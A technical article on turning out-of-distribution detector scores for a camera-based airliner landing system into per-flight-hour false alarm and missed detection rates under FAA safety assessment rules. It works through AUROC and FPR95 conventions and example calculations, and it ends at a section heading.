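# Converting out-of-distribution detector scores into false alarm and missed detection rates per flight hour

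## What a safety assessment asks for and what a detector reports

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector runs alongside a learned model, such as a neural network that finds a runway in a camera image. It scores how unfamiliar each input is and flags inputs unlike the model's training data. Engineers add a detector because such networks usually perform well on images that resemble their training data but less predictably on others.

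Researchers grade out-of-distribution detectors by running them on labelled images and measuring the share they get wrong. But an engineer seeking approval for a system on an airliner has to estimate how often each dangerous situation will arise per hour of flight. Converting the share of errors into an hourly rate takes information that the detector's test results do not contain, such as how often an aircraft meets unfamiliar conditions.

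### A camera that helps an aircraft land

An airliner can use a forward-facing camera and software to work out where it is relative to the runway. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) includes a visual landing guidance system among the use cases in its concept paper on machine learning. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical three-stage design, adapted from one by the company Daedalean. The first stage draws a box around the runway. The second crops the image to that box and locates key points, typically the runway's four corners. The third calculates the aircraft's position and attitude, which doesn't require machine learning. The corners' coordinates on the ground are known, so the software searches for the position and attitude from which the camera would see them at the pixels where the second stage found them.

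Errors in the first two stages propagate to the third. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, built a network that estimates the uncertainty of each key point it predicts. They warn that on OOD images the network may assign very low uncertainty to a badly wrong answer, so they add a separate check that accepts or rejects each result.

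A camera running continuously at 30 frames per second produces 108,000 frames in an hour. An approach that begins 3 nautical miles from the runway at 140 knots lasts 3/140 of an hour, or about 77 seconds, and yields about 2,300 frames. The frame rate and speed are round assumptions. The distance comes from Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), who tested monitors for a runway finder between 3 and 0.08 nautical miles out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. Their range is part of a "generic landing approach cone", a set of realistic aircraft positions and attitudes. The idea of the cone comes from *LARD* (2023), the paper behind a public dataset of runway images, which drew on aeronautical standards. Bougacha and colleagues work from 6,000 metres to 280 metres before the runway threshold, which takes 79 seconds at 140 knots and so gives a similar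 number of frames.

### Failure conditions and their limits

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires a system safety assessment for new airliner designs. Its rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024), in force since September 2024, describes the assessment as a structured process for identifying risks in the design of aircraft systems and showing that the systems meet safety requirements. The rule closely follows its European counterpart. The FAA's advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives guidance on how to comply. Manufacturers may propose other methods, but the circular defines the terms used in the assessment.

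Its basic unit is the failure condition, a condition that affects the airplane, its occupants or other people and is caused or contributed to by one or more failures or errors, which the FAA treats as distinct. The definition also accounts for the phase of flight, the weather and other outside events. A failure condition is therefore a situation rather than a broken part. For the landing camera, one would be "The camera software gives a wrong position and no alarm comes in time." Another would be "Guidance is lost late in the approach," which a false alarm can cause if the alarm switches the function off. The circular discusses a similar case, predictive windshear systems, which warn of sudden wind changes ahead. Their software may be complex, but the FAA summarizes their potential failures as false alerts, misleading information and loss of the ability to predict windshear.

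Each failure condition gets a severity class, and each class has a limit on how often the condition may occur.

| Class | Effect | Probability term | Upper limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins or slight extra workload for the crew | Probable | 10⁻³, for reference only |
| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins or significant extra workload; possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ |
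| Hazardous | Large reduction in safety margins, a crew too burdened to be relied on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ |

Conditions with no effect on safety have no limit, and manufacturers need not calculate a probability for minor ones. A fleet of 500 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would accumulate 1.5 million flight hours annually. At the limits for the other classes, a major failure condition would occur somewhere in that fleet 15 times a year, a hazardous one about once in seven years, and a catastrophic one about once in 670 years.

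The last figure comes from a rough estimate. In the 1960s the British Civil Aviation Authority, working on the certification of Concorde, put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system causes. Adding up every hazard on the aircraft proved impractical, so the authority assumed that there were no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour. The limit therefore applies to each failure condition separately. In addition, no single failure may lead to a catastrophic failure condition, however unlikely that failure is, so a calculated probability cannot satisfy this rule.

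The circular states all these limits as "on the order of" the figure given. Under the circular, the FAA may accept a calculated rate up to twice the limit for a remote failure condition and up to three times the limit for the two rarer categories. A rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ could therefore be acceptable for a major failure condition, 3 × 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous one and 3 × 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic one. The FAA may accept larger factors case by case for very low probabilities, because the underlying failure data are seldom precise. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten is well outside the normal allowance.

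All the limits refer to the average probability per flight hour. To define it, the FAA takes the fleet, meaning every airplane of the type, and divides the number of occurrences predicted over the fleet's whole service life by the total hours it is expected to operate. In practice, analysts usually calculate it from a single typical flight:

average probability per flight hour = (probability of the failure condition on an average flight) ÷ (average flight duration in hours)

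If a condition can arise at any point in a two-hour flight, and does so on four flights in ten million, its average probability per flight hour is 4 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ 2, or 2 × 10⁻⁷. Although it is called a probability, this quantity behaves like a rate, because it is the number of events divided by the number of flight hours. A separate rule on at-risk time covers conditions that can arise in only one phase of flight, such as the approach.

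### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of mistake

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, list several reasons an image can be unfamiliar: sensor faults (such as a blurred camera), fog or rain beyond what the designers anticipated, training data that under-represent rare or dangerous cases, and use in places the system was not designed for. Some of these change only how the scene looks, as when a model trained on daylight images is used at night. Others introduce something new, such as a kind of object absent from the training set.

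Dario and colleagues used a simple detector that follows an earlier aviation design by Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), described in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*. The detector measures four properties of every training image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It fits a smooth curve, a beta distribution, to the spread of each property and marks off the extreme values with a cut-off such as 1 percent. In operation, it measures the same properties of each new image and flags the image if any one of them falls outside its normal range. For example, it would flag an unusually dark image even if the other three properties were normal.

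This procedure compares a score with a threshold. The score is how far out the most extreme of the four properties lies, and the threshold is the cut-off. Many other detectors calculate the score from the neural network's internal signals or its stated confidence, but they also produce one number per frame and flag the frame if the number passes the threshold. A flag is distinct from an alarm, which reaches the crew or switches the function off, and there may be further logic between the two.

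On a single frame, the detector can flag a familiar image, which is a false positive, or pass an unfamiliar one, which is a false negative. The terms "false alarm" and "missed detection" are better kept for the corresponding events in flight, which may involve hundreds of frames.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but tends to increase the other. Suppose five familiar images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and five unfamiliar ones score 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95. A threshold of 0.85 catches two of the unfamiliar images and flags none of the familiar ones. Lowering it to 0.55 catches four but adds one false positive. At 0.35, the detector catches all five and wrongly flags two. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs as rates, with the share of familiar images flagged on the horizontal axis and the share of unfamiliar images flagged on the vertical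 axis. It runs from the bottom-left corner, where the threshold is so high that nothing is flagged, to the top-right corner, where everything is. Machine-learning papers usually summarize the curve with one number, either AUROC, the area under it, or FPR95, the false positive rate at one chosen point on it.

Dario and colleagues ran their detector on 2,212 ordinary synthetic images of 79 runways that were not used in training. It flagged 19.1 percent of the images, according to the sum of the shares they publish. Four cut-offs of 1 percent should flag at most 4 percent of images like those in the training set, or 8 percent if each cut-off applies at both ends of the range. Some of the extra flags may be correct, since the test set includes some images from outside the intended conditions. The rest suggest that a threshold set on 22 training runways flags more than the intended share of images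 of new runways.

They then corrupted the same images artificially. With the heaviest fog, the detector flagged 94.7 percent and missed 5.3 percent. With a medium "frosted" blur, it flagged 19.4 percent, hardly more than with no corruption, and missed 80.6 percent. At the same threshold, the detector's miss rate thus varied by a factor of about fifteen depending on the corruption, far more than the FAA's allowance of two or three. A single miss rate means little until someone specifies which unfamiliar conditions the aircraft will meet, and in what proportions.

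### Shares of images and events per hour

A false positive rate is the conditional probability that the detector flags an image, given that the image is familiar. A false negative rate is the conditional probability that it doesn't flag an image, given that the image is unfamiliar. Both rates are fractions of images, while the limits in the FAA's table are numbers of events per flight hour.

Multiplying a detector's false positive rate by the number of frames gives the number of flagged frames, but the number of alarms also depends on how those frames are spread over time and how the software handles them. A false positive rate of 1 percent would give 1,080 flagged frames per hour of running, or about 23 per approach. If all 23 came in a single run of three quarters of a second, as the sun glinted off a wet runway, the crew would get one alarm. If they came singly, spread over the approach,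 the crew might get 23 alarms, or none if the software ignores isolated flags.

Treating each flagged frame as a separate event also leads to absurdly strict targets. If losing the guidance late in the approach counts as a major failure condition, its rate must stay within 10⁻⁵ per hour. For an hour of continuous running, which is 108,000 frames, the false positive rate per frame could then be at most 10⁻⁵ ÷ 108,000, or roughly one frame in eleven billion.

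Missed detections can also be spread across many flights or concentrated in a few. The detector missed 5.3 percent of heavily fogged images. If those misses were spread evenly, each foggy approach would have about 120 unflagged frames, but the detector would flag nearly all the others and the crew would have ample warning. If they were concentrated, the detector could miss one foggy approach in nineteen from beginning to end. In either case, the hourly rate depends on how often the aircraft flies into such fog. An airline that meets it on one approach in ten has a hundred times the exposure of one that meets it on one in a thousand, even with the same camera and detector.

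Safety specialists have not closed this gap. Hodge and colleagues rightly want requirements that developers can measure, and they suggest specifying a detector by its false positive rate at a given true positive rate (the share of unfamiliar inputs that it flags). That gives developers a clear target, but meeting it would still not give an assessor a figure to compare with 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

Published results use different denominators, so they need care even before any conversion. Dario and colleagues give an "availability cost" of 15.0 percent for their detector on the ordinary images. This is the share of all test images that the runway finder got right but the detector rejected, not a share of familiar images or a count of alarms. They consider this availability insufficient for safety-critical use, and 15 percent of an approach would be about 350 frames.

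The test sets contain no timing information. Dario and colleagues treat every image independently. For their newer dataset, Bougacha and colleagues generated ten random aircraft poses in each of three segments of the approach, for every runway and every image source. This is a sensible way to cover many viewpoints, but consecutive images are not consecutive moments of a flight, so the data don't show how long an unfamiliar condition lasts or how many flights would meet one.

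## What AUROC and FPR95 say about alarm rates

An engineer can recover one point on the ROC curve from a published FPR95 if the paper states which class it treats as positive. That point is usually far from where a landing camera would have to operate. AUROC alone doesn't give any point on the curve, and neither number includes the threshold.

### AUROC measures ranking

AUROC is the probability that a random OOD image scores as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one. In the earlier threshold example, the five familiar images scored 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and the five unfamiliar ones scored 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95, which makes 25 possible pairs. The unfamiliar image at 0.4 outranks three familiar images, those at 0.6 and 0.7 outrank four each, and the top two outrank all five. The unfamiliar image ranks higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.84. Random scores would give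 about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every score would double the threshold needed for a given result but leave AUROC unchanged, so AUROC doesn't determine the threshold or the share of frames flagged.

AUROC also doesn't depend on how common OOD images are. *What Information Matters?* (2026), a paper on detecting unfamiliar graph data, warns that AUROC can overstate a detector's performance when OOD inputs are rare. It recommends also reporting the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD. Suppose one frame in a thousand is OOD, and a detector flags 95 percent of OOD frames and 5 percent of familiar ones. Fewer than 2 percent of the flagged frames would be OOD. On a test set that was half OOD, the same detector would have a precision of 95 percent. The area under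 the precision-recall curve therefore helps only if the test set has a realistic share of OOD frames.

### The two meanings of FPR95

FPR95 is the false positive rate at a 95 percent true positive rate. Researchers set the threshold so that the detector gets 95 percent of the positive class right, then measure the share of the negative class it gets wrong. They disagree about which class to call positive.

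FPR95 has two meanings, depending on which images a paper treats as positive. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treats OOD images as positive, following the general practice of calling the anomaly positive. FPR95 is then the share of familiar images that the detector flags when it catches 95 percent of OOD images. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), which introduced the ODIN detector, treats familiar images as positive. The threshold is then set so that the detector flags 5 percent of familiar images, and FPR95 is the share of OOD images that it misses. Both conventions are still in use. *What Information Matters?* follows the first, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) follows the second.

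| | OOD images are positive | Familiar images are positive |
|---|---|---|
| Share of familiar frames flagged | FPR95 | 5%, by construction |
| Share of OOD frames missed | 5%, by construction | FPR95 |
| Landing camera with an FPR95 of 20% | 21,600 flagged frames per hour of familiar images; 5% of OOD frames missed | 5,400 flagged frames per hour of familiar images; 20% of OOD frames missed |

When familiar images are the positive class, even a detector with a perfect FPR95 of zero would flag 5,400 familiar frames an hour, or about 115 on each approach. Lowering FPR95 reduces the number of missed OOD frames but doesn't change the number of familiar frames flagged.

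The direction of the score doesn't settle which meaning of FPR95 a paper intends. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) defines FPR95 as the share of OOD images that score at or below the 95th percentile of familiar scores, which is a miss rate. It does so even though a higher score in the detectors it tests means a more unfamiliar image, which might suggest that OOD is the positive class.

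Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, pointed out this mismatch and found that some papers don't define the positive class at all. They list the original *OpenOOD* (2022) among the papers that treat familiar images as positive, so its successor appears to have switched. They also list a 2017 paper by Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel that set the field's standard baseline, though Zhang and colleagues cite that paper as a precedent for treating unfamiliar images as positive.

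The two meanings can appear in the same table. Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021), in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, treat OOD as positive and write that the work they compare against does too. But their FPR95 figures for ODIN, such as 25.5 percent on a set called Tiny ImageNet, match those that Liang and colleagues calculated with familiar images as positive. The same table gives 1.91 percent for their own method, which by their definition is the share of familiar images flagged. Their method is probably better on these images, since its AUROC is also higher (0.9945 against 0.921), but the two percentages measure different errors. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define FPR95 as the share of OOD samples that the model takes for familiar ones, then describe it as showing a "propensity for false alarms",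 although on an aircraft those errors would contribute to missed detections.

Treating OOD as positive also has the drawback that the threshold depends on the OOD images in the test. A paper with five OOD test sets reports five FPR95 values, each at a different threshold, but the landing camera needs one threshold for fog, glare and conditions that nobody thought to test. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue that researchers should fix one threshold without using the final OOD test sets.

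They tried this with ODIN on a network trained to classify small pictures of ten kinds of object. At a threshold that flagged 5 percent of familiar images, the detector missed 4.3 percent of Tiny ImageNet's pictures of other objects, 11.4 percent of pictures of scenes and 50.9 percent of pictures of house numbers. With a threshold chosen on a separate set of OOD images, the misses fell to 0.5, 1.9 and 17.0 percent, but the detector flagged 19.6 percent of familiar images. For the landing camera, that would be about 21,100 frames an hour.

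### Estimating detection at a low flag rate

If a paper gives only AUROC, an engineer can still estimate how many OOD frames the detector would catch at a chosen flag rate by assuming a shape for the score distributions. Engineers usually assume that scores for familiar frames follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that scores for OOD frames follow the same curve shifted to a higher mean, d′.

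Take one random OOD score and subtract one random familiar score. The difference also follows a normal curve, with mean d′ and standard deviation √2. AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

AUROC = Φ(d′ ÷ √2), and therefore d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The detector flags a share α of familiar frames when the threshold t is Φ⁻¹(1 − α). At that threshold, it flags a share Φ(d′ − t) of OOD frames.

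An example target of one false flag per million frames would mean about one falsely flagged frame every nine hours of camera operation. The limit on nuisance alarms determines the real target. The example target requires a threshold of 4.75. An AUROC of 0.99 gives a d′ of 1.414 × 2.326, or 3.29, so the detector catches Φ(3.29 − 4.75), or about 7 percent, of OOD frames. An AUROC of 0.999 raises d′ to 4.37 and the share caught to about 35 percent.

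| AUROC | d′ | OOD frames caught with 5% of familiar frames flagged (5,400 an hour) | With 0.1% flagged (108 an hour) | With one in a million flagged (0.1 an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 57% | 10% | 0.2% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 75% | 22% | 0.8% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 95% | 58% | 7% |
| 0.999 | 4.37 | 99.7% | 90% | 35% |
| 0.9999 | 5.26 | over 99.9% | 98% | 69% |

Under this assumption, the two versions of FPR95 are equal because the curves are mirror images. At an AUROC of 0.99, both are 5 percent.

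The formula works fairly well at the 5 percent level. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested one image classifier on many sets of OOD photographs, with familiar images as the positive class. On NINCO, a hand-checked set, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.967. The formula predicts that it would miss 17.0 percent of the OOD images, and they measured 16.9 percent. On a set of textures, where the AUROC was 0.941, the formula predicts 29 percent and they measured 21 percent.

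The data can't confirm the last column of the table. Among 48,365 familiar images, the expected number scoring above a one-in-a-million threshold is only 0.05. If even a few familiar frames score much higher than a normal curve predicts, the threshold has to rise to keep the same false alarm rate, and the detector will catch fewer OOD frames than the table suggests.

### Equal AUROC, different alarm rates

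Unless we assume normal curves, we can infer almost nothing from AUROC about performance at low flag rates. Suppose detector A scores 1 percent of familiar frames, perhaps those with sun glinting off a wet runway, higher than any OOD frame. Detector B scores 1 percent of OOD frames lower than any familiar frame. Both rank everything else correctly, so each puts 99 percent of familiar-OOD pairs in the right order and has an AUROC of 0.99.

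Detector B can catch 99 percent of OOD frames without flagging any familiar frames, while detector A can't catch any OOD frames until it has flagged 1 percent of familiar frames, or 1,080 an hour. FPR95 wouldn't show this difference because it is either 0 or 1 percent for each detector under either convention.

Detection rates also differ widely in less extreme cases. If the scores still follow normal curves with an AUROC of 0.99, a detector set to one false flag per million catches 7 percent of OOD frames when the OOD and familiar scores are equally spread out. It catches 59 percent when the OOD scores are twice as spread out as the familiar ones, and fewer than one in 100,000 when they are half as spread out.

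AUROC is the share of OOD images a detector catches, averaged over all false positive rates from 0 to 100 percent. Rates below one in a million make up a millionth of that range, so performance there can change AUROC by at most 0.000001.

In a related criticism, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that AUROC depends on how much the familiar and OOD scores overlap, but not on how far apart they are. Two detectors can both have perfect AUROC even if one has a wide gap between the two groups of scores and the other has almost none. A slightly misplaced threshold would cause many errors in the second detector but hardly affect the first. The researchers proposed another metric, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which is the average of the areas under two curves, the false positive rate and the false negative rate plotted against the threshold. They acknowledged that rescaling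 the scores changes AUTC and that it gives both kinds of error equal weight. AUTC averages over all thresholds, so it can't give an alarm rate either, but the two curves can because they show both error rates at each threshold.

### Current benchmark scores

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested EVA02-L, a large image classifier, on fifteen sets of OOD images and reported the best of 21 detectors for each set. FPR95, here the share of OOD images missed when the detector flags 5 percent of familiar images, ranged from 1.2 percent for photographs of plants to 65.0 percent for their own set. That set contains 655 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, that do not belong to any of the thousand classes in the version they used. Across all the models they tested, no practical method had an FPR95 below 51 percent on this set. These results are somewhat optimistic for a real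 system, which can't pick the best detector for each kind of unfamiliar image after the fact.

In their results, AUROC and FPR95 also rank two image sets differently by difficulty. The best AUROC was slightly higher on their own set than on another difficult set (0.842 versus 0.833), but the best FPR95 was much worse (65.0 percent versus 48.2 percent). Different detectors achieved the best AUROC and the best FPR95, so these figures do not describe a single detector.

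Researchers can also inflate a detector's test results by fitting it to the same kind of OOD images they test it on. Lee and Kang fitted a simple linear detector to the internal signals of ImageNet classifiers. AUROC averaged 0.9891 on new images from an OOD dataset used in fitting, but 0.9165 when they withheld the whole dataset. They use d′ for part of their analysis because AUROC compresses differences near its maximum. With the formula above, d′ falls from 3.24 to 1.95. At one false flag per million, the estimated share of OOD images caught falls from 6.6 percent to 0.3 percent. The landing camera's detector could have the same problem if engineers fitted it to fog images from one generator and tested it on other fog images from the same generator.

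### How soon the flag comes

A crew also needs the alarm in time, and AUROC and FPR95 do not measure delay. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) measured it on a simulated lunar lander controlled by a neural network. A third of the way through each run, the researchers introduced one of nine faults, such as sensor noise, delayed observations or a stuck engine control. They compared eight detectors on twenty runs per fault. The detection delay was the number of time steps from the start of the fault to the detector's first flag, or the maximum of 334 if it never raised one.

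One detector predicts the lander's next state and uses the prediction error as its score. Averaged over the nine faults, it had the best AUROC (0.874) and FPR95 (37.8 percent, with OOD as positive), but it was the slowest, with a mean delay of 272 steps. Another detector computes its score from statistics of recent observations, such as their mean and variance. It came second on AUROC (0.839) and FPR95 (38.4 percent) and was the fastest, with a mean delay of 49 steps.

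For eight of the nine faults, the detector with the best AUROC also had the best FPR95. The main disagreement was between these two metrics and delay. Mittag and colleagues attribute the slow detector's delay to its threshold, which they set at the highest score it gave to fault-free data held back for this purpose. For most of the other detectors, they used a high percentile of fault-free scores. A lower threshold would have made the slow detector faster but increased its false flags, so the delays reflect the choice of threshold as well as the quality of the scores.

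The experiment also showed how a trend over time can inflate AUROC. One detector's score tended to be higher late in a run even without a fault. Its AUROC was 0.901 when Mittag and colleagues compared scores after the fault with scores before it, but 0.539, barely better than chance, when they compared the post-fault scores with scores from the same time steps in fault-free runs. A landing camera's OOD score might also drift as the runway grows in the image, so testers should compare OOD and familiar frames taken at the same distance from the runway.

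### What a test report needs to include

An engineer needs to know the threshold and how the developers chose it before converting test results into hourly rates. Both error rates should come from the same threshold. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) comes close to this with TPR5, the share of OOD samples that a detector catches when it flags 5 percent of familiar ones. TPR5 would be more useful for the landing camera if testers replaced the 5 percent with a flag rate that the aircraft could tolerate.

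The report should also include the highest scores among the familiar frames, because those frames cause the false flags. With the thousand highest scores, their images and the total number of familiar frames, an assessor could calculate the flag rate at any high threshold and look for causes such as glare.

Miss rates should be reported separately for each type of OOD condition, such as fog, darkness or a dirty lens, and for each level of severity. In the lunar lander test, the AUROC of the prediction-based detector rose from 0.61 to 0.93 as one fault went from mild to severe. With separate figures, an assessor can weight each condition by how often aircraft meet it. These are still miss rates for unfamiliar frames, whether or not the runway finder gets them wrong.

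The results should also cover frames in which the runway finder draws no box. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that in OOD tests of object detectors, AUROC and FPR95 can't show that the model failed to detect an unfamiliar object at all.

Finally, the report needs to include every frame's score in order, with a time and a flight identifier. Without the ordered scores, a reader can't tell whether flagged frames were consecutive or isolated, or how long the aircraft had been in fog before the first flag.

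## Writing the equation for the hourly rate

An encounter is one continuous period in which the aircraft meets an OOD condition. If a test report groups frame scores by flight, an engineer can calculate how often the detector raises no alarm during a whole encounter. To get an hourly rate, the engineer also needs the number of encounters per flight hour and the chance that the runway finder makes a dangerous error during one. Errors on familiar inputs add to this rate, because an OOD detector has little chance of catching them.

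### What can go wrong

Two of the landing camera's failure conditions are a wrong position with no timely alarm and the loss of guidance through a false alarm. The detector adds a third, because it can stop working without anybody noticing.

In *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a thesis with Leonardo Helicopters on a runway alignment system, Dalla Corte (2026) says the learned model alone can fail in two ways, by not responding or by returning a value unacceptably far from the truth. Dalla Corte counts OOD inputs among the causes of such misleading values and suggests that engineers sometimes analyse a frozen output separately, since its causes and means of detection are different.

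A failed detector has no immediate effect, because the guidance continues and is usually right. The FAA still treats the loss of an alerting function as a failure condition in itself, and classes it as major unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. The detector should therefore fail silently no more than about 10⁻⁵ times per flight hour.

The severity of a wrong position depends on the weather and on what other guidance the crew has. The calculations below treat it first as major and then as hazardous.

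### The equation and a worked case

Unsafe errors can occur on unfamiliar inputs or on familiar ones, so the equation has a part for each:

unsafe errors without a timely alarm, per approach = (E × U × M) + (F × N)

| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| E | Exposure rate: encounters with an OOD condition per approach | 10⁻³ |
| U | Probability that the model makes an unsafe error during an encounter | 0.3 |
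| M | Probability that no alarm comes in time, given an encounter with an unsafe error | 0.05 |
| F | Unsafe errors on familiar inputs per approach | 10⁻⁵ |
| N | Probability that no alarm comes in time for an unsafe error on familiar inputs | 0.95 |

The values are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic. An alarm is timely if, in the FAA's terms, the aircraft and crew can still prevent the outcome. An error is unsafe if following the guidance would endanger the aircraft, and M is the probability of missing such an error. If the detector misses a patch of fog but the runway finder still gives the right position, the failure condition has not occurred.

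For unfamiliar inputs, the rate is 10⁻³ × 0.3 × 0.05, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per approach. With one approach per flight, this counts as 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per flight hour under a rule explained below. The FAA allows up to twice the major limit of 10⁻⁵, so the detector would narrowly pass.

Familiar inputs add 0.95 × 10⁻⁵, which brings the total to 2.45 × 10⁻⁵, above the allowance. N is high because an OOD detector measures how unfamiliar an input is, not whether the runway finder is wrong. If the detector flags one familiar approach in twenty, and does so no more often when the runway finder is wrong, it catches one in twenty of these errors by chance.

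A perfect OOD detector would reduce M to zero but leave the 0.95 × 10⁻⁵ from familiar inputs. That rate is just within the major limit and 95 times the hazardous limit. To reduce it, engineers would need a more accurate runway finder or a check on its output, like the one Valentin and colleagues added to their landing system.

The equation also gives the detector performance that a stricter limit requires. For a hazardous failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻⁷:

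M = 10⁻⁷ ÷ (10⁻³ × 0.3) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻⁴

The detector could miss only one unsafe encounter in 3,000, a miss probability 150 times lower than the assumed 0.05. Even that probability would use up the whole limit. If the engineer reserved half of the limit for familiar inputs, M would have to fall to 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, and F × N would have to fall from 0.95 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁸.

The equation has no factor for a crew that ignores an alarm or reacts wrongly. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to calculate probabilities of crew error. If specialists judge that the crew will recognize the alarm and can respond without excessive workload, the analysis may assume a correct response. An alarm that comes too late for the crew to act must therefore count as a miss.

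### Why the equation counts encounters

An engineer might prefer to start from an error rate per frame, which is easier to measure. Dalla Corte derived formulas for converting it into a rate per flight hour, where p is the probability of a bad output on one frame and N is the number of frames per hour. If a single bad frame causes the failure, the probability of failure in an hour is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If the failure takes k bad frames in a row, the formula is (N ÷ k) × pᵏ.

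Both formulas assume that errors on successive frames are independent. Dalla Corte proposes an error limit of 5 percent of frames, less a safety margin, for models whose errors could cause a major failure condition. If a runway finder is wrong on 5 percent of frames and runs at 30 frames per second, the single-frame formula makes failure almost certain within an hour. If failure takes a full second of wrong frames, the other formula gives a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁶ per hour. Neither result is believable, because fog that causes an error on one frame usually causes one on the next. Dalla Corte left the formulas out of the thesis's main framework because of their strong assumptions.

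Counting encounters avoids this problem because the engineer measures U and M over whole encounters, however long they last. The remaining difficulty is that encounters differ. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023), which also uses vision-based landing as its example, asks applicants to list the conditions in which a model will operate and the expected proportion of each. Rare cases then contribute to the failure probability in proportion to how likely they are in operation.

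The same weighting works for unfamiliar conditions. The engineer calculates E × U × M separately for heavy fog, low sun, a dirty lens and so on, then adds the results. A rare condition can account for most of the sum if the detector almost always misses it. The detector that Dario and colleagues tested was about fifteen times as likely to miss a frosted blur as heavy fog. If that ratio held for whole encounters, and unsafe errors were equally likely in both conditions, blur would contribute more misses than fog even if it occurred one-tenth as often.

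### Lost guidance and dead detectors

An alarm that switches off the guidance causes a loss of function even if the alarm is correct, so the rate of lost guidance includes both alarms on familiar inputs and alarms during encounters. Suppose the detector catches 95 percent of encounters, regardless of whether the runway finder errs. With the assumed values, alarms during encounters would by themselves switch off the guidance on 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ of approaches. The runway finder would have been accurate in 70 percent of those cases.

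The important quantity for a dead detector is how long its failure can go unnoticed. Suppose its hardware fails silently 10⁻⁵ times per flight hour, the limit for a major failure condition, and mechanics check it every 100 flight hours. The probability that it is dead rises from zero after one check to 10⁻³ just before the next, and averages 5 × 10⁻⁴. This just meets an FAA criterion that the failure rate multiplied by the longest time the failure can stay hidden should not exceed 1/1000 for hidden failures that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition.

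When the detector is not working, no unsafe error raises an alarm. The runway finder makes 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ unsafe errors per approach on familiar and unfamiliar inputs combined, and the probability that the detector is not working is 5 × 10⁻⁴, so detector failures add 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ × 5 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. This is negligible against the major limit but by itself exceeds the hazardous limit of 10⁻⁷. If the detector instead tested itself before every two-hour flight, the probability that it is not working on the approach would be at most 2 × 10⁻⁵, and detector failures would add only about 6 × 10⁻⁹.

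The self-test has to cover the whole path from image to alarm. A detector that always returns a low score would pass a test that checks only whether the software is running. Engineers could give the detector a stored image that should trigger a flag.

### One approach counts as one hour

The camera guides the aircraft for about 77 seconds of a flight that may last many hours. Dividing 2.45 × 10⁻⁵ by the length of an eight-hour flight would give 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, which is well within the major limit. On a one-hour flight, the same camera would exceed the limit, although the approach would be no more dangerous.

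The FAA's circular rules out this averaging in paragraph 7.6.1.4. When a failure condition can occur only in certain phases of flight, the analyst has to calculate its probability per flight and then divide by one hour:

2.45 × 10⁻⁵ per flight ÷ 1 hour = 2.45 × 10⁻⁵ per flight hour

The number stays the same when the unit changes. The engineer doesn't divide by the at-risk time either. Using 77 seconds, or 0.021 hours, would give 1.1 × 10⁻³ per hour, more than a hundred times the major limit.

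The rule treats every landing the same, regardless of cruise length. For flights shorter than an hour, it is more lenient than ordinary averaging, which would double the hourly rate for a half-hour flight. The calculation also assumes one approach per flight, which is nearly true. The circular puts go-arounds, in which the crew abandons an approach and usually tries again, at 7 × 10⁻⁴ per flight.

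Even under the rule, the detector's hardware can develop a hidden failure during the cruise, so its failure probability still depends on all the flight hours since the last successful test.

### How often aircraft meet unfamiliar conditions

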